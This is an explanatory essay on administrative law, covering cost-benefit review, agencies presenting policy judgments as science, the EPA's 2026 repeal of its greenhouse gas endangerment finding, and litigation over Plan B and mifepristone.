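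Legal scholars disagree about how hard judges should push agencies to quantify. Jonathan Masur and Eric Posner, in *Cost-Benefit Analysis and the Judicial Role* (2018), want courts to require cost-benefit analysis unless Congress has ruled it out, and think judges have shown that they can review it competently. In earlier work they argued that an agency with poor data should state its best guess and revise it as evidence comes in. An agency that adopts the $2 billion rule because it expects the benefits to exceed the costs has in effect already guessed that the rule cuts the risk by at least 0.2 points, and stating that guess lets other people check it.

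John Coates studied six financial regulations in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of Financial Regulation* (2015) and concluded that nobody could produce precise and reliable estimates of their costs and benefits. Finance affects the whole economy, and people change their behavior in response to the rules, so relationships that held in the past may not hold in the future. He thinks the estimates would be little better than guesses and could make an agency's policy choices look like science. If courts demanded them, agencies would spend years defending figures they didn't believe.

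Cass Sunstein, who ran the White House review office under President Obama, is closer to Masur and Posner but makes more allowance for what agencies don't know. In *Cost-Benefit Analysis and Arbitrariness Review* (2017), he argues that an agency's failure to quantify can be arbitrary unless the statute forbids quantification or the agency has a good reason, such as a real lack of information. In those cases he favors break-even analysis. He has suggested that a rule costing $600 million and meant to prevent a financial crisis could survive in court without a figure for its benefits.

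Coates's objection is strongest for rare disasters, because the probability that matters most is the one with the least data. If some experts think the $2 billion rule would cut the yearly risk by 0.5 points and others think 0.05, its benefits are worth $5 billion a year or $500 million, and the agency can't use break-even analysis to tell which estimate is right. But experts sometimes disagree within a narrower range. If their estimates ran from 0.3 to 2 points, the rule would pay for itself on all of them, and the agency could justify it without choosing one. Asking for the range would be a reasonable compromise consistent with the case law. Even in *Business Roundtable*, the D.C. Circuit asked the SEC to estimate campaign costs, which companies had been paying for years, and not the probability of an unprecedented event.

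## Policy judgments presented as scientific findings

An agency with a range of risk estimates usually has to pick one to set a limit. For saccharin, the artificial sweetener, estimates for the same exposure ran from one death per billion people to 1,200 cancer cases per million, depending on the curve the analyst used to extrapolate from high doses to low ones. In a country of 200 million people, the lowest estimate means probably no deaths, and the highest means 240,000 cancer cases. A regulator might pick a figure near the top because it would rather restrict a harmless sweetener than leave a dangerous one on sale. This is a science-policy judgment, a choice that science informs but can't settle. The curves come from scientific theory, but no experiment can show which of those two mistakes is worse.

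The National Research Council, which advises the government on science, has separated the science from the policy in the choice of the straight-line model of cancer risk. It treats as scientific conclusions that the model has substantial support and is more cautious than most plausible alternatives, but it treats preferring a cautious model when nobody knows which one is right as policy. Michael Taylor, a lawyer who commented on the EPA's draft cancer guidelines in the 1980s, thought such caution was sound public health policy but warned, "don't mistake that for a scientific decision".

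Small choices of this kind can together change a risk estimate greatly. In one assessment of perchloroethylene, a dry-cleaning solvent, analysts considered two options for each of three choices: using data from rats or mice, scaling the dose by body weight or surface area, and relating dose to risk with a straight or a curved line. The highest estimate was 35,000 times the lowest. Because the differences multiply, an average of about 33-fold per choice is enough to produce that range.

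### The science charade

Regulators often don't say that they have made policy choices. *The Science Charade in Toxic Risk Regulation* (Wagner 1995) argues that agencies exaggerate what science contributed to their standards so that they don't have to answer for the policy. Some do it without noticing, because they hand the whole problem to their scientists. Others do it deliberately, and a few choose the result first and then look for studies to support it.

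She attributes the charade mostly to incentives, and courts create some of the strongest. Judges demand a detailed technical justification for a standard, but defer to the agency once the dispute looks scientific, especially at the "frontiers of science", as in *Baltimore Gas*. They respond less predictably to policy choices that an agency states openly. She cites research by Jerry Mashaw and David Harfst, who found that judges' second-guessing helped push NHTSA, the agency in the airbag case, away from general rules and toward recalls of defective cars. In her view, these incentives make the charade "almost obligatory".

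Wagner also sees *Benzene* as a warning against candor. OSHA, alone among the agencies, had admitted that nobody could quantify cancer risks precisely, and it lost. But the plurality faulted OSHA for regulating without a finding of significant risk, not for admitting uncertainty. Agencies may have learned the wrong lesson from the case, but they did respond to it by producing numerical estimates even when they had little confidence in them.

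Her best-documented example is the EPA's 1979 standard for ozone. The agency's scientists couldn't agree on a number, and the defensible options ran from 0.08 to 0.25 parts per million. White House economists worried about the cost of a strict standard, while an assistant administrator who had come from the Natural Resources Defense Council wanted to keep the existing 0.08. Douglas Costle, the EPA's administrator, first proposed 0.10, then settled on 0.12. He later said that any number would have been "a political loser no matter what you did" and called the decision a value judgment.

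In its published explanation of the standard, the EPA gave about 15 pages of scientific justification, mentioned the economic impact in four sentences, and attributed the final choice to "informed scientific judgment". The D.C. Circuit upheld the standard in 1981, finding that the EPA had considered the relevant studies rationally.

This is good evidence that the agency hid a policy choice, but weaker evidence that it did so because courts defer to science. The EPA believed the Clean Air Act prohibited it from considering cost, and the D.C. Circuit agreed in 1980. If Costle had written that 0.12 was a compromise with the White House economists, he would have admitted to something unlawful.

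In 1982 the EPA declined to regulate formaldehyde under the Toxic Substances Control Act. In a 16-page memorandum, it presented the decision as almost entirely scientific and departed from its usual assumptions about cancer without saying so. But the EPA had dropped formaldehyde as a priority seven months before the date of the memorandum, after closed meetings with the industry. Roy Albert, who led the agency's scientific advisory committee on cancer risk, told Congress that the science was "clearly tailored to fit the decision". In 1984, under a new administrator, the EPA reversed itself, even though new studies in the meantime had, if anything, weakened the case for regulation.

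The formaldehyde case shows how easily officials can reach opposite conclusions from much the same evidence and call both science. But the pressure in 1982 seems to have come from the industry and the new administration rather than from judges. Wagner also recognizes these political pressures. Changing how courts review rules would therefore probably remove only part of the problem.

### What the charade costs

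People who might have useful views on how much risk to accept can't easily contribute when an agency presents the question as one about dose-response curves. Advocacy groups can hire experts, but they too tend to argue about the science rather than the policy, since accusing an agency of incompetence is more persuasive than disagreeing with its values.

The 1989 scare over Alar, a chemical that kept ripening apples on the tree, shows how presenting policy judgments as scientific findings affects public debate. The NRDC announced that Alar would cause 240 cancers per million children who ate average amounts of treated food, and 910 per million among heavy consumers. The EPA's estimate was lower, mainly because it made different assumptions about how potent the chemical was and how much fruit children ate. Neither the NRDC nor the industry explained that much of the disagreement was over assumptions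 the data couldn't settle. Frightened shoppers stopped buying apples, and the manufacturer withdrew Alar within months.

Presenting policy judgments as scientific findings also hinders research. If an agency reports one figure without the assumptions behind it, other scientists can't tell which assumptions to check or which gaps are worth filling. Manufacturers have less reason to study their own chemicals if the best-studied ones are the most likely to be regulated.

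Wagner thinks the charade also slows regulation, because scientists keep looking for answers that research can't provide. In two decades the EPA set standards for only seven of the 189 hazardous air pollutants that Congress eventually listed. When the agency began basing its water standards on available technology instead of health risks, it went from regulating about two pollutants a year to seven or eight. That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the charade, because technology-based standards don't require an estimate of a safe dose and would probably be quicker to set even if agencies were completely candid about their policy judgments.

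Boyd's *De-Risking Environmental Law* (2024) reports that the EPA has been reassessing the cancer risk of dioxin for more than 30 years, with estimates that differ by a factor of 1,000 and no agreed way to finish. Boyd blames quantitative risk assessment, which in his view turns political disagreements into endless arguments about technique. If he is right, agencies would need to label policy choices more clearly and also adopt a rule for when to stop studying and decide. Latin's *Good Science, Bad Regulation, and Toxic Risk Assessment* (1988) argues that a scientist can reasonably withhold judgment until better data arrive, but a regulator who does so has chosen to leave things as they are, which favors whoever gains from the current rules.

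### Whether courts punish candor

Courts have often upheld openly cautious choices, which is the main difficulty for Wagner's argument. In *Ethyl*, the D.C. Circuit accepted that the EPA had to make policy judgments from inconclusive studies, and it did the same for the airborne lead standard in 1980. Wagner acknowledges both cases but replies that the judges never required the EPA to say which of its judgments were policy. That is a fair criticism of the courts, but it also means that an agency could have been more candid without obviously losing, so "almost obligatory" seems too strong, at least under a precautionary statute.

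Later research that she co-wrote weakens the premise that judges accept agencies' science without scrutiny. In *Rethinking Judicial Review of Expert Agencies*, Fisher, Pascual and Wagner (2015) read every court opinion on challenges to the science behind the EPA's national air standards. Judges examined the science more rigorously over time, particularly once the EPA began to explain in advance how it would weigh the evidence, because they could then hold the agency to its own method. Fisher and colleagues chose this program because it was probably a best case, so judges may be less rigorous elsewhere.

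Agencies can also make the opposite mistake and treat a question as policy after the evidence has largely answered it. The EPA's goal of zero chloroform in drinking water is a good example. Conrad (2003), who referred to this mistake in the title of *The Reverse Science Charade*, called Wagner's article one of the most significant of the previous decade on environmental regulation, although he was a lawyer for the chemical industry's trade association.

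The EPA's revised air standards of 1997 show why more science doesn't always produce a better explanation. The agency set an ozone limit of 0.08 parts per million, averaged over eight hours, and new limits on fine particles. It had found no clearly harmless level of either pollutant. In *Shifting Sands* (2004), Cary Coglianese and Gary Marchant argue that the EPA wrongly presented science as the whole basis for these standards, which drew attention away from inconsistencies in its reasoning.

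The ozone limit shows the problem most clearly. If no level is safe, evidence of harm is a reason to go below 0.08, and below any other level above zero. The EPA rejected 0.07 partly because the health effects were less certain at that level, but they were also less certain at 0.08 than at 0.09. To explain why it stopped at 0.08, the agency needed to say how much uncertain risk it was prepared to leave. The most natural reason for stopping was that further cuts would cost too much, but the Clean Air Act did not allow the EPA to consider cost, as *Whitman* confirmed. The D.C. Circuit upheld the standards in 2002 anyway, so the incomplete explanation affected the quality of the debate more than the outcome in court.

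### Choices without a reason, and political reasons

Adrian Vermeule's *Rationally Arbitrary Decisions in Administrative Law* (2015) considers cases where an agency has good reason to make a choice, but nobody can attach probabilities to the outcomes and no reason favors one option over another. Vermeule thinks even a coin flip could be rational in such a case and that courts should accept the result. Judges could still ask whether the agency had made a reasonable effort to gather information, unless the value of gathering more was just as uncertain.

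His argument applies well to the choice of an exact number. Suppose the evidence supports a limit between 40 and 50 units, no study distinguishes 44 from 46, and a statutory deadline is approaching. If a court insists on a reason for choosing 45, the agency will probably invent one. The Ninth Circuit came close to demanding this kind of reason for the EPA's pesticide safety factors, though it had a better justification than usual because Congress had set a starting point.

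Vermeule's argument is less persuasive for the larger choices. An agency deciding between 5 and 50 units can usually say whether it would rather risk too much regulation or too little, and the statute may specify which risk to prefer. If courts too readily accepted "we had to pick something" as a justification, agencies would have less reason to look for evidence.

Kathryn Watts, in *Proposing a Place for Politics in Arbitrary and Capricious Review* (2009), argues that courts should accept some political reasons as well. Under her proposal, an agency could state in the record that a new president gives more weight to jobs and less to small health risks, and courts would treat that as a legitimate reason for the rule. She excludes raw partisan politics, such as rewarding a political ally. Rehnquist had defended something similar in the airbag case. In *Sierra Club v. Costle* (1981), the D.C.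 Circuit declined to turn rulemaking into "a rarified technocratic process, unaffected by political considerations", and upheld a power plant rule despite White House involvement because the factual record supported it.

Watts's proposal would make reversals like the EPA's 2026 repeal of its greenhouse gas finding easier to evaluate, since readers could see how much of the change came from new evidence and how much from new priorities. But under *State Farm*, a decision is arbitrary if it relies on a factor Congress has forbidden the agency to consider, so disclosing a political reason of that kind can't justify the decision. Her approach wouldn't have helped Costle, because his unstated reason, cost, was a forbidden factor.

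### An invented reason

The Supreme Court confronted a false explanation in *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019). Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross had decided to add a citizenship question to the 2020 census, saying the Justice Department needed the answers to enforce the Voting Rights Act. Census Bureau experts advised against the question, predicting that fewer households with noncitizens would respond and that existing government records would provide better data.

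Chief Justice Roberts, writing for the Court, found the decision itself reasonable. He reasoned that the evidence didn't clearly favor either method and that Ross was entitled to choose between reasonable options under uncertainty, even against his experts' advice. The four other conservative justices joined him on that point.

Roberts then joined the four liberal justices in sending the decision back because of the reason Ross had given for it. Documents from outside the original record showed that Ross had wanted the citizenship question from early in his tenure, that his staff had looked for another department to request it, and that the Justice Department had asked only after Commerce officials approached it. Roberts concluded that the voting-rights explanation "seems to have been contrived". The administration soon dropped the question.

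Courts probably would not use this ruling to strike down most policy judgments presented as science. Roberts said that courts may not reject a decision merely because officials had other, unstated reasons or because politics influenced them. A regulator who calls a cautious estimate "the best science" has usually left out part of the real reason rather than invented a false one. Challengers also rarely get to see documents outside the administrative record. The 1982 formaldehyde decision would be more vulnerable today because the agency gave its scientific explanation months after it had set the matter aside.

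### What a candid finding would look like

Wagner would have agencies list each question that science couldn't answer, state what they assumed, and give the basis for each choice. For the invented solvent in furniture glue, the agency might write that household use would cause about 300 cancers over 30 years on a straight-line model and none on a threshold model. It would say that the rat data fit both models and that no practical experiment could tell them apart. It would then explain that it chose the straight-line model because it considered allowing 300 avoidable cancers a worse mistake than imposing an unnecessary cap on glue, and describe the evidence that would lead it to change that choice.

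She also proposed that Congress amend the APA so that courts would strike down a rule if the agency hadn't clearly identified the policy judgments behind it, but defer heavily to those judgments if it had. She conceded that judges might not know enough science to enforce the distinction between policy judgments and scientific findings. The current APA doesn't guarantee heavy deference to an agency that discloses its policy judgments.

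Whether candor is safer therefore depends largely on the statute. Under a precautionary law, the solvent agency's explanation would probably help it. The glue makers' best argument is that another model fits the data, and the agency would already have conceded this and explained why it didn't matter. The FCC won *Prometheus* in much the same way, by admitting the gaps in its data. But the fisheries agency in the lobster case said openly that it favored the whales, and it lost because the judges thought Congress hadn't authorized it to favor them. After *Loper Bright*, if an agency openly states a preference for caution, challengers can argue that the statute doesn't allow it, and the judge will decide that question without deferring to the agency.

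Hiding the preference might have postponed that defeat, though the lobstermen's experts could have inferred the preference from the assumptions. An agency unsure of its authority would do better to check whether its rule would still be justified on a less cautious estimate, as the CPSC did with its second magnet rule.

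## The greenhouse gas endangerment finding and its repeal

In 2003 the EPA refused to regulate greenhouse gases from cars and trucks. In 2009 it found that these gases endanger the public, and in February 2026 it withdrew that finding. Section 202(a) of the Clean Air Act did not change during this period. It requires the EPA to set standards for any air pollutant from new vehicles that, in its Administrator's judgment, causes or contributes to air pollution "which may reasonably be anticipated to endanger public health or welfare". Lawyers call that judgment an endangerment finding, and once the EPA makes one, it has to regulate.

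### The refusal to decide

In 2003, the EPA denied a petition from 19 organizations to regulate greenhouse gases. It said the gases weren't air pollutants under the Clean Air Act, and that it wouldn't regulate them even if they were. It thought the science was still developing, and it preferred voluntary programs, research and international negotiation to what it called a piecemeal approach.

In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), the Supreme Court rejected 5–4 both of the EPA's reasons for refusing to regulate greenhouse gases from new vehicles. The Clean Air Act defines an air pollutant as almost any substance that enters the outdoor air, and the majority had "little trouble" concluding that this covers greenhouse gases. It then held that the EPA's policy reasons couldn't justify its refusal, because Congress had asked for a scientific judgment. The agency could decline to act if it found that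 greenhouse gases don't contribute to climate change, or if it reasonably explained why it couldn't or wouldn't decide. Scientific uncertainty would justify not deciding only if it kept the EPA from making a reasoned judgment.

Scientific uncertainty is difficult to justify as a reason for not deciding whether greenhouse gases contribute to warming. If studies project between one and four degrees of future warming, scientists disagree widely about the amount, but every estimate in that range supports the conclusion that the gases contribute.

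The Court did not order the EPA to make a finding. It called its review of a refusal to make a rule "extremely limited". The EPA lost mainly because it had answered a different question from the one in the statute. Justice Scalia, in dissent, thought the Administrator had reasonably exercised his judgment by declining to regulate.

### The finding and the 2012 challenge

The 2009 finding covered six gases, including carbon dioxide and methane. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Clean Air Act* (2026), the EPA drew mainly on assessments by the UN's climate panel, a US government research program and the National Research Council. The agency expected more deaths in heat waves, worse ozone pollution, the spread of some diseases carried by food and water, and more injuries from extreme weather. It also expected damage to coasts, forests and water supplies, though it accepted that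 farming might benefit at first.

The EPA also had to find that vehicles contribute to climate change. In 2005 American vehicles produced about 4 percent of the world's greenhouse gas emissions and 23 percent of the country's. The agency admitted that it would usually want a larger share when dealing with local pollution. But climate change has so many sources that each could be exempted on the ground that the others produce most of the emissions.

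Industry groups and several states challenged the finding in *Coalition for Responsible Regulation v. EPA* (2012). They argued, among other things, that the EPA should have specified what concentration of greenhouse gases, or how much warming, is dangerous. The D.C. Circuit followed *Ethyl*, the leaded gasoline case, and held that the EPA did not have to quantify the point at which a risk becomes a danger. The court also held that the agency could rely on published assessments instead of redoing the research, and that some remaining uncertainty did not invalidate the finding.

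The Supreme Court declined to review this part of the ruling. But the EPA had never set a threshold below which a contribution is too small to count, and its main factual argument in 2026 was about that point.

### What the repeal relies on

When the EPA proposed the repeal in August 2025, it argued that the act doesn't cover climate change and that, even if it does, the science behind the 2009 finding was too pessimistic. For the scientific argument, it relied largely on a report by the Climate Working Group, five outside scientists whom the Department of Energy had recruited to criticize mainstream climate science. In response, 85 climate scientists wrote that the report misrepresented the research, and the National Academies sent the EPA a new review of the evidence that greenhouse gases cause harm.

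Two environmental organizations sued over the working group under the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which requires such groups to hold open meetings, release their records and have a fair balance of views. In January 2026 a federal judge declared that the group had violated all three requirements, according to a timeline by Harvard's environmental law program (EELP).

The EPA then dropped the scientific argument. The final rule, *Rescission of the Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding* (2026), states that the agency does not rely on the working group's report for any part of its decision, although the Administrator "continues to harbor concerns" about the science. The scientific argument had attracted the largest share of the 572,000 written comments, and the EPA did not fully answer them because it no longer needed the argument. Under *Chenery*, the government's lawyers now can't defend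 the repeal in court by arguing that climate change is less dangerous than the EPA thought in 2009.

The agency says each of its remaining grounds is enough to justify the repeal.

| Ground for the repeal | Kind of question | What a later administration could do if courts accept it |
|---|---|---|
| "Air pollution" covers only pollution that harms people through local or regional exposure | Law | Nothing, unless Congress changes the act |
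| Congress has not clearly authorized the EPA to set climate policy | Law | Nothing, unless Congress changes the act |
| The EPA must set standards at the same time as it makes a finding | Law | Issue a new finding together with new standards |
| New vehicles' own emissions must do enough harm to count | Law and fact | Issue a new finding with evidence about those vehicles |
| Standards for vehicles would be futile | Fact and policy | Weigh the evidence again and explain the change |

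*Eliminating the Foundation*, an analysis for the Harvard program (Kranz, Jenks and Dewey, 2026), suggests that the EPA presents its interpretation as the single best reading of the act in order to bind future administrations.

### Whether the act covers climate change

The government's best textual argument draws on the provision's history. Congress wrote the original version in 1965, when it was concerned with problems like smog. By the EPA's count, regulators used it in at least 15 rules before 2009, all to deal with local or regional pollution. The agency argues that if anything that affects the global climate counts as air pollution, it might even have to regulate water vapor. It reads *Massachusetts* as deciding only that greenhouse gases are "air pollutants", not that climate change is "air pollution". The Supreme Court did hold in *Utility Air Regulatory Group v. EPA* (2014) that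 "air pollutant" has a narrower meaning in some other parts of the act.

The challengers can reply that section 202(a) doesn't contain the words "local or regional", and that the act's definition of welfare mentions climate. In *Massachusetts* the Court held that the EPA has "the statutory authority to regulate the emission of such gases" from new vehicles. It also told the agency to decide whether the gases contribute to climate change, which would have been pointless if climate change could never count as air pollution. *Loper Bright* doesn't help the government much, because the majority in 2007 thought the text was unambiguous and didn't defer to the agency.

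The challengers have the better argument in the D.C. Circuit, which is bound by Supreme Court precedent. The justices are harder to predict. In a 2026 tariff case, Justice Gorsuch, writing only for himself, described the 2014 decision as holding that "air pollutant" does not include greenhouse gases. Kranz and colleagues object that the decision concerned permits for large facilities such as power plants, and that the Court expressly distinguished vehicles.

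The EPA also argues that, before making a finding, it should have considered the cost of standards and asked whether new American vehicles do significant harm by themselves. Its best authority on cost is *Michigan*, but the provision in that case required the EPA to regulate if "appropriate and necessary", and section 202(a) has no such phrase. On harm, the agency can say that Congress can't have meant to include every trace of a pollutant, but "contribute" normally describes one cause among several, and in *Ethyl* the D.C. Circuit let the EPA count lead from gasoline as part of a total that included lead from food.

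The major questions argument relies mostly on *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), in which the Supreme Court struck down a plan to shift electricity generation away from fossil fuels because Congress had not clearly authorized it. The EPA says its vehicle standards likewise pushed carmakers toward electric cars, at a cost of trillions of dollars, while Congress preferred incentives to mandates. The challengers can answer that the Court rejected an early version of this argument in *Massachusetts*, and in 2014 called greenhouse gas standards for vehicles a "modest step". *West Virginia* was also about how the EPA regulated power plants, not whether their emissions were dangerous. The government's argument therefore looks stronger against the strict standards of 2024 than against the 2009 finding, which didn't require electric cars or any other technology.

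### The futility argument

To support its factual argument, the EPA modeled what would happen if every car and truck in the United States, old and new, stopped emitting greenhouse gases. It then halved the results to approximate the effect of its 2024 standards.

| Scenario | Warming avoided by 2050 | Warming avoided by 2100 | Sea-level rise avoided by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No emissions from any US vehicle | 0.013°C | 0.037°C | 1.4 cm |
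| Half that effect | 0.007°C | 0.019°C | 0.7 cm |

The government argues that a rule should reduce the danger that justifies it, however serious that danger is. The EPA assumed for this purpose that standard climate models are valid, and still found an effect of 1 percent or less of the projected change. In the airbag case, the Supreme Court accepted that serious doubt about whether a rule will work can justify repealing it, if the agency properly explains the doubt.

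The challengers' best reply again comes from *Massachusetts*, where the EPA argued that regulating American cars would do too little to help the states that were suing. The majority answered that agencies usually reduce large problems step by step, and that American vehicles made a "meaningful contribution" to greenhouse gas levels. The government can say that this passage was about standing, not about whether a rule is worth its cost. But the government's argument that the effect is too small would also apply to almost any other source. If twenty-five sources each produced 4 percent of the world's emissions, a regulator could decline to regulate any of them on this ground, even though together they produced all of the emissions.

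The EPA's main comparison is also weak. The agency notes that measured global temperature varied by 0.14°C between 2016 and 2025, almost four times the 0.037°C in its model. This suggests that the effect would be hard to detect, but it could still be harmful. If each degree of warming cost the country $500 billion a year and damage were proportional to warming, 0.019°C would cost $9.5 billion a year, even though nobody could pick it out of the temperature record.

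Whether avoiding that damage would justify the standards depends on their cost. The EPA calls the costs immense but says it did not rely on its own cost-benefit analysis. The Congressional Research Service reports that the analysis found net benefits from the repeal in three of four scenarios and left out the health effects of other air pollutants.

A court should probably defer to the EPA's temperature estimates if its method was sound. But whether 0.019°C is too little to matter is a policy judgment that no climate model can settle, and the EPA set no threshold for it. The agency would also have trouble if only the futility argument survived, because the 2009 finding might then still stand, and under section 202(a) the EPA "shall" set standards after making such a finding.

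### The analysis behind the futility argument

The Clean Air Act requires the EPA to publish the data and methods behind a proposed rule so that people can comment on them. The challengers say the EPA didn't do this for the futility analysis. They argue in a motion of July 29, 2026, that the proposal relied on the working group's report and that the EPA replaced it in the final rule with "previously undisclosed methodologies, data, assumptions, and inputs" (quoted in Menton, 2026, *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation*).

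The EPA has a reasonable answer. It had raised futility in the proposal and asked for evidence on it. Some commenters submitted climate modeling, and the agency checked their results by running its own, using models whose development the National Academies had encouraged. If an agency had to take new comments every time it checked a commenter's work, it might never finish a rule. Menton, a blogger who supports the repeal, calls the challengers' objection "beyond trivial".

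The temperature figures are central to the futility argument, and outsiders might have found mistakes in them. The final rule gives the halved sea-level effect for 2050 as 0.005 cm, but half of the EPA's full estimate of 0.09 cm is 0.045 cm. This may be only a misprint, and it wouldn't change the conclusion, but it is the kind of error that commenters catch. In the cases on pool slides, asbestos and window blinds, courts faulted agencies for disclosing important data too late.

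Under the Clean Air Act, a court could strike down the repeal for this procedural error only if the challengers showed a substantial likelihood that the rule would otherwise have been significantly different. The EPA will argue that its legal grounds justify the repeal without any modeling. If the court rejects those grounds, the missing round of comments becomes much more important.

The act also generally prevents challengers from raising an objection in court that they didn't raise during the comment period. If they had no chance to raise it then, they have to ask the EPA to reconsider the rule. Environmental and health groups and 24 state attorneys general asked for reconsideration in April. Chemnick (2026) reported in *EPA faces lawsuit over endangerment repeal process* that environmental and health groups sued over the repeal process in June.

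### Contradicting an earlier finding

*Fox* requires a more detailed explanation when an agency's new findings contradict its old ones. The agency has to say why it is disregarding the facts it accepted before.

The scientific argument in the proposal would have triggered this requirement. The EPA would have had to explain what was wrong with its 2009 conclusions about heat deaths, ozone and rising seas, or what had changed since then. It avoided most of that work by relying on the meaning of the statute instead, but after *Loper Bright* it had no chance of deference on its reading of the statute.

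*Fox* applies less clearly to the futility argument. The EPA admits that it used to measure the benefit of vehicle standards in tons of emissions and dollars, and now measures it in degrees and centimeters. The government can argue that it is asking a new question about the same emissions, so it hasn't contradicted any earlier factual finding. The challengers can point out that the EPA found in 2009 that the vehicles' share was large enough to matter, and wrote in 2024 that every ton avoided "has benefits for centuries". The challengers seem right that *Fox* calls for a fuller explanation, because vehicles' contribution was one of the two things the EPA had to decide in 2009, and it has now reached the opposite conclusion. The American transportation sector's share of global emissions has fallen since then, but Kranz and colleagues say the EPA doesn't explain why that justifies abandoning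 the standards altogether.

The EPA also cites the 2024 presidential election as an "independent and sufficient basis" for revising its legal interpretations. An election is a good reason for an agency to reconsider a question, as Rehnquist argued in the airbag case. But an election can't change what a statute means if, as the EPA also says, the statute has one best reading, fixed when Congress enacted it.

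### The D.C. Circuit case and the power plant rules

Health and environmental groups filed the lead case, *American Public Health Association v. EPA*, No. 26-1037, on February 18, 2026, the day the EPA published the repeal. Eighteen young people, an electric-vehicle trade association and a coalition of 24 states and about a dozen local governments also sued. The repeal took effect on April 20.

On April 22 the court set deadlines for preliminary motions and said it would ask for briefing proposals only after resolving them, according to Menton (2026), in *Endangerment Finding Litigation Update*. One motion asked the judges to suspend the repeal, and a July 29 motion asked them to pause the case for 30 days because of the dispute over the futility analysis. In mid-August the court still had procedural motions to decide and had set no schedule for briefs on the merits, according to Watts Up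 With That?'s *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation* (2026). Menton and the website both oppose the 2009 finding and accuse the challengers of stalling. A new administration could take office in 2029 and drop the government's defense.

Only the vehicle standards depended directly on the 2009 finding, but the EPA also cited it as scientific support for its rules on aircraft, power plants and oil and gas facilities. *A Supreme Court case may be slowing Trump's next climate rollback* (Chemnick, 2026) reported in August that a separate repeal of the power plant standards had been under White House review since May. People who follow the EPA expected it to argue again that the Clean Air Act gives it no authority over greenhouse gases.

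That argument would be awkward for the Justice Department. Boulder, Colorado, is suing oil companies over climate damage, and the department planned to tell the Supreme Court on October 5 that the act makes the EPA, not the states, the main regulator of these emissions. In its brief, the department acknowledged the vehicle repeal in a footnote but pointed out that the EPA had not repealed its finding for power plants.

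## Courts and the FDA on emergency contraception and mifepristone

Courts have contradicted one another in a long dispute over mifepristone, a drug that ends early pregnancies. In May 2026 a federal court held that the FDA had probably lacked enough evidence to loosen its restrictions on the drug. In July another federal court, reviewing the same decision, held that the FDA had lacked enough evidence to keep the remaining restrictions. An earlier dispute, over the emergency contraceptive Plan B, also raised the question of when a judge may overrule the agency on a drug's safety.

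### The age limit on Plan B

Plan B is a hormonal pill that can prevent pregnancy if a woman takes it soon after sex, so the time needed to get a prescription matters. In 2003 its manufacturer asked the FDA to let people buy it without one. A panel of outside experts voted 23–4 in favor, and the FDA's scientific reviewers agreed. Senior FDA officials rejected the request in 2004, citing a lack of data on girls under 16. In 2006 the FDA allowed sales without a prescription, but only to people 18 and older.

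In *Tummino v. Torti* (2009), Judge Edward Korman, a federal trial judge in New York, held that the FDA had acted in bad faith, mostly because of how officials had made the decision. They had responded to political pressure, apparently settled on a refusal before the scientific reviews were finished, and departed from the FDA's usual practice of applying data on older users of contraceptives to younger ones. The agency's drug center thought 17-year-olds could use Plan B safely, but the commissioner chose 18 as the age limit, partly because pharmacies were used to enforcing that age for other products. Korman ordered the FDA to make Plan B available to 17-year-olds without a prescription and to reconsider the age limit.

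In 2011 the FDA's scientists concluded that a one-pill emergency contraceptive was safe without a prescription for anyone who could become pregnant, and the commissioner, Margaret Hamburg, agreed. Kathleen Sebelius, the Secretary of Health and Human Services, overruled them. She pointed out that about 10 percent of girls are physically able to have children by age 11, and said the manufacturer's studies did not cover the youngest girls.

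In *Tummino v. Hamburg* (2013), Judge Edward Korman called Health Secretary Kathleen Sebelius's decision to keep age restrictions on emergency contraception "politically motivated, scientifically unjustified, and contrary to agency precedent." He thought very few 11-year-olds would use the drug, and that it would be among the safest sold without a prescription. He gave the FDA 30 days to lift the restrictions. The government appealed, but in June 2013 it dropped the appeal and approved the one-pill version for sale without a prescription to all ages.

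Sebelius's defenders can say that Congress gave authority over drugs to the Secretary, who may disagree with her staff, and that a company asking to sell a drug to people of every age should have data on all of them. The second argument would be stronger if the FDA had usually demanded such data. The government also objected that Korman should have sent the decision back to the agency instead of dictating the result. He thought sending it back would be pointless after so many years of delay.

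### The 2023 rulings on mifepristone

Patients take mifepristone a day or two before a second drug, misoprostol. When the FDA approved mifepristone in 2000, patients had to see a doctor three times and doctors had to report serious complications. In 2016 the FDA extended its use from seven weeks of pregnancy to ten, let nurse practitioners prescribe it, cut the required visits to one, and stopped requiring prescribers to report nonfatal complications. The agency stopped enforcing the requirement for that one visit in 2021, during the pandemic, and formally dropped it in January 2023.

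Doctors and medical groups opposed to abortion sued in Texas. In April 2023 Judge Matthew Kacsmaryk suspended the drug's original approval, writing that the FDA had relied on "plainly unsound reasoning and studies that did not support its conclusions". He objected, among other things, that trial patients had received ultrasound scans, which the FDA did not require in ordinary use. A court can fairly ask about that difference, though the FDA could answer that doctors have other ways to date a pregnancy.

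Some of Kacsmaryk's evidence was much weaker than the FDA's. To describe how women feel after taking the drug, he cited a study of 98 anonymous posts on the website Abortion Changes You, whose contributors are unlikely to be typical. He also cited a study of emergency room visits by Medicaid patients. In 2024 the publisher, Sage, retracted that study and another he had cited, because of undeclared conflicts of interest and reviewers' criticism of the methods. The researchers rejected the criticism.

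The Fifth Circuit took a narrower view in August 2023. The *Memorandum Ruling* (2026) of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Louisiana recounts that the appeals judges left the original approval in place but found the later changes probably unlawful. They objected that the FDA had not considered the combined effect of the 2016 changes. The FDA's lawyers answered that several of its studies had tested some of the changes together. The judges' objection was reasonable if they wanted the FDA to discuss whether the changes might interact, but demanding a single study of all the changes at once would go beyond what *Prometheus* requires.

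Their best objection was about missing data. In 2021 the FDA relied heavily on the small number of complications in its reporting system, five years after it had stopped requiring prescribers to report most of them. Suppose 1,500 patients a year have serious complications and survive, and prescribers report only a tenth of these cases once reporting is voluntary. The FDA will receive 150 reports. If sending the drug by mail then doubles the number of complications, it will receive 300, still far fewer than the original 1,500 cases.

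The FDA has a partial answer, because it looked at reports from January 2020 to September 2021, when it enforced the in-person requirement only some of the time. The reporting rules were the same throughout, so a jump from 150 to 300 might have been visible. But nobody knew whether prescribers had kept reporting the same share of complications. Prescribers still had to report deaths, but at one published rate of 0.65 deaths per 100,000 medication abortions, there would be about three deaths a year among half a million patients, too few to show quickly whether the risk had changed.

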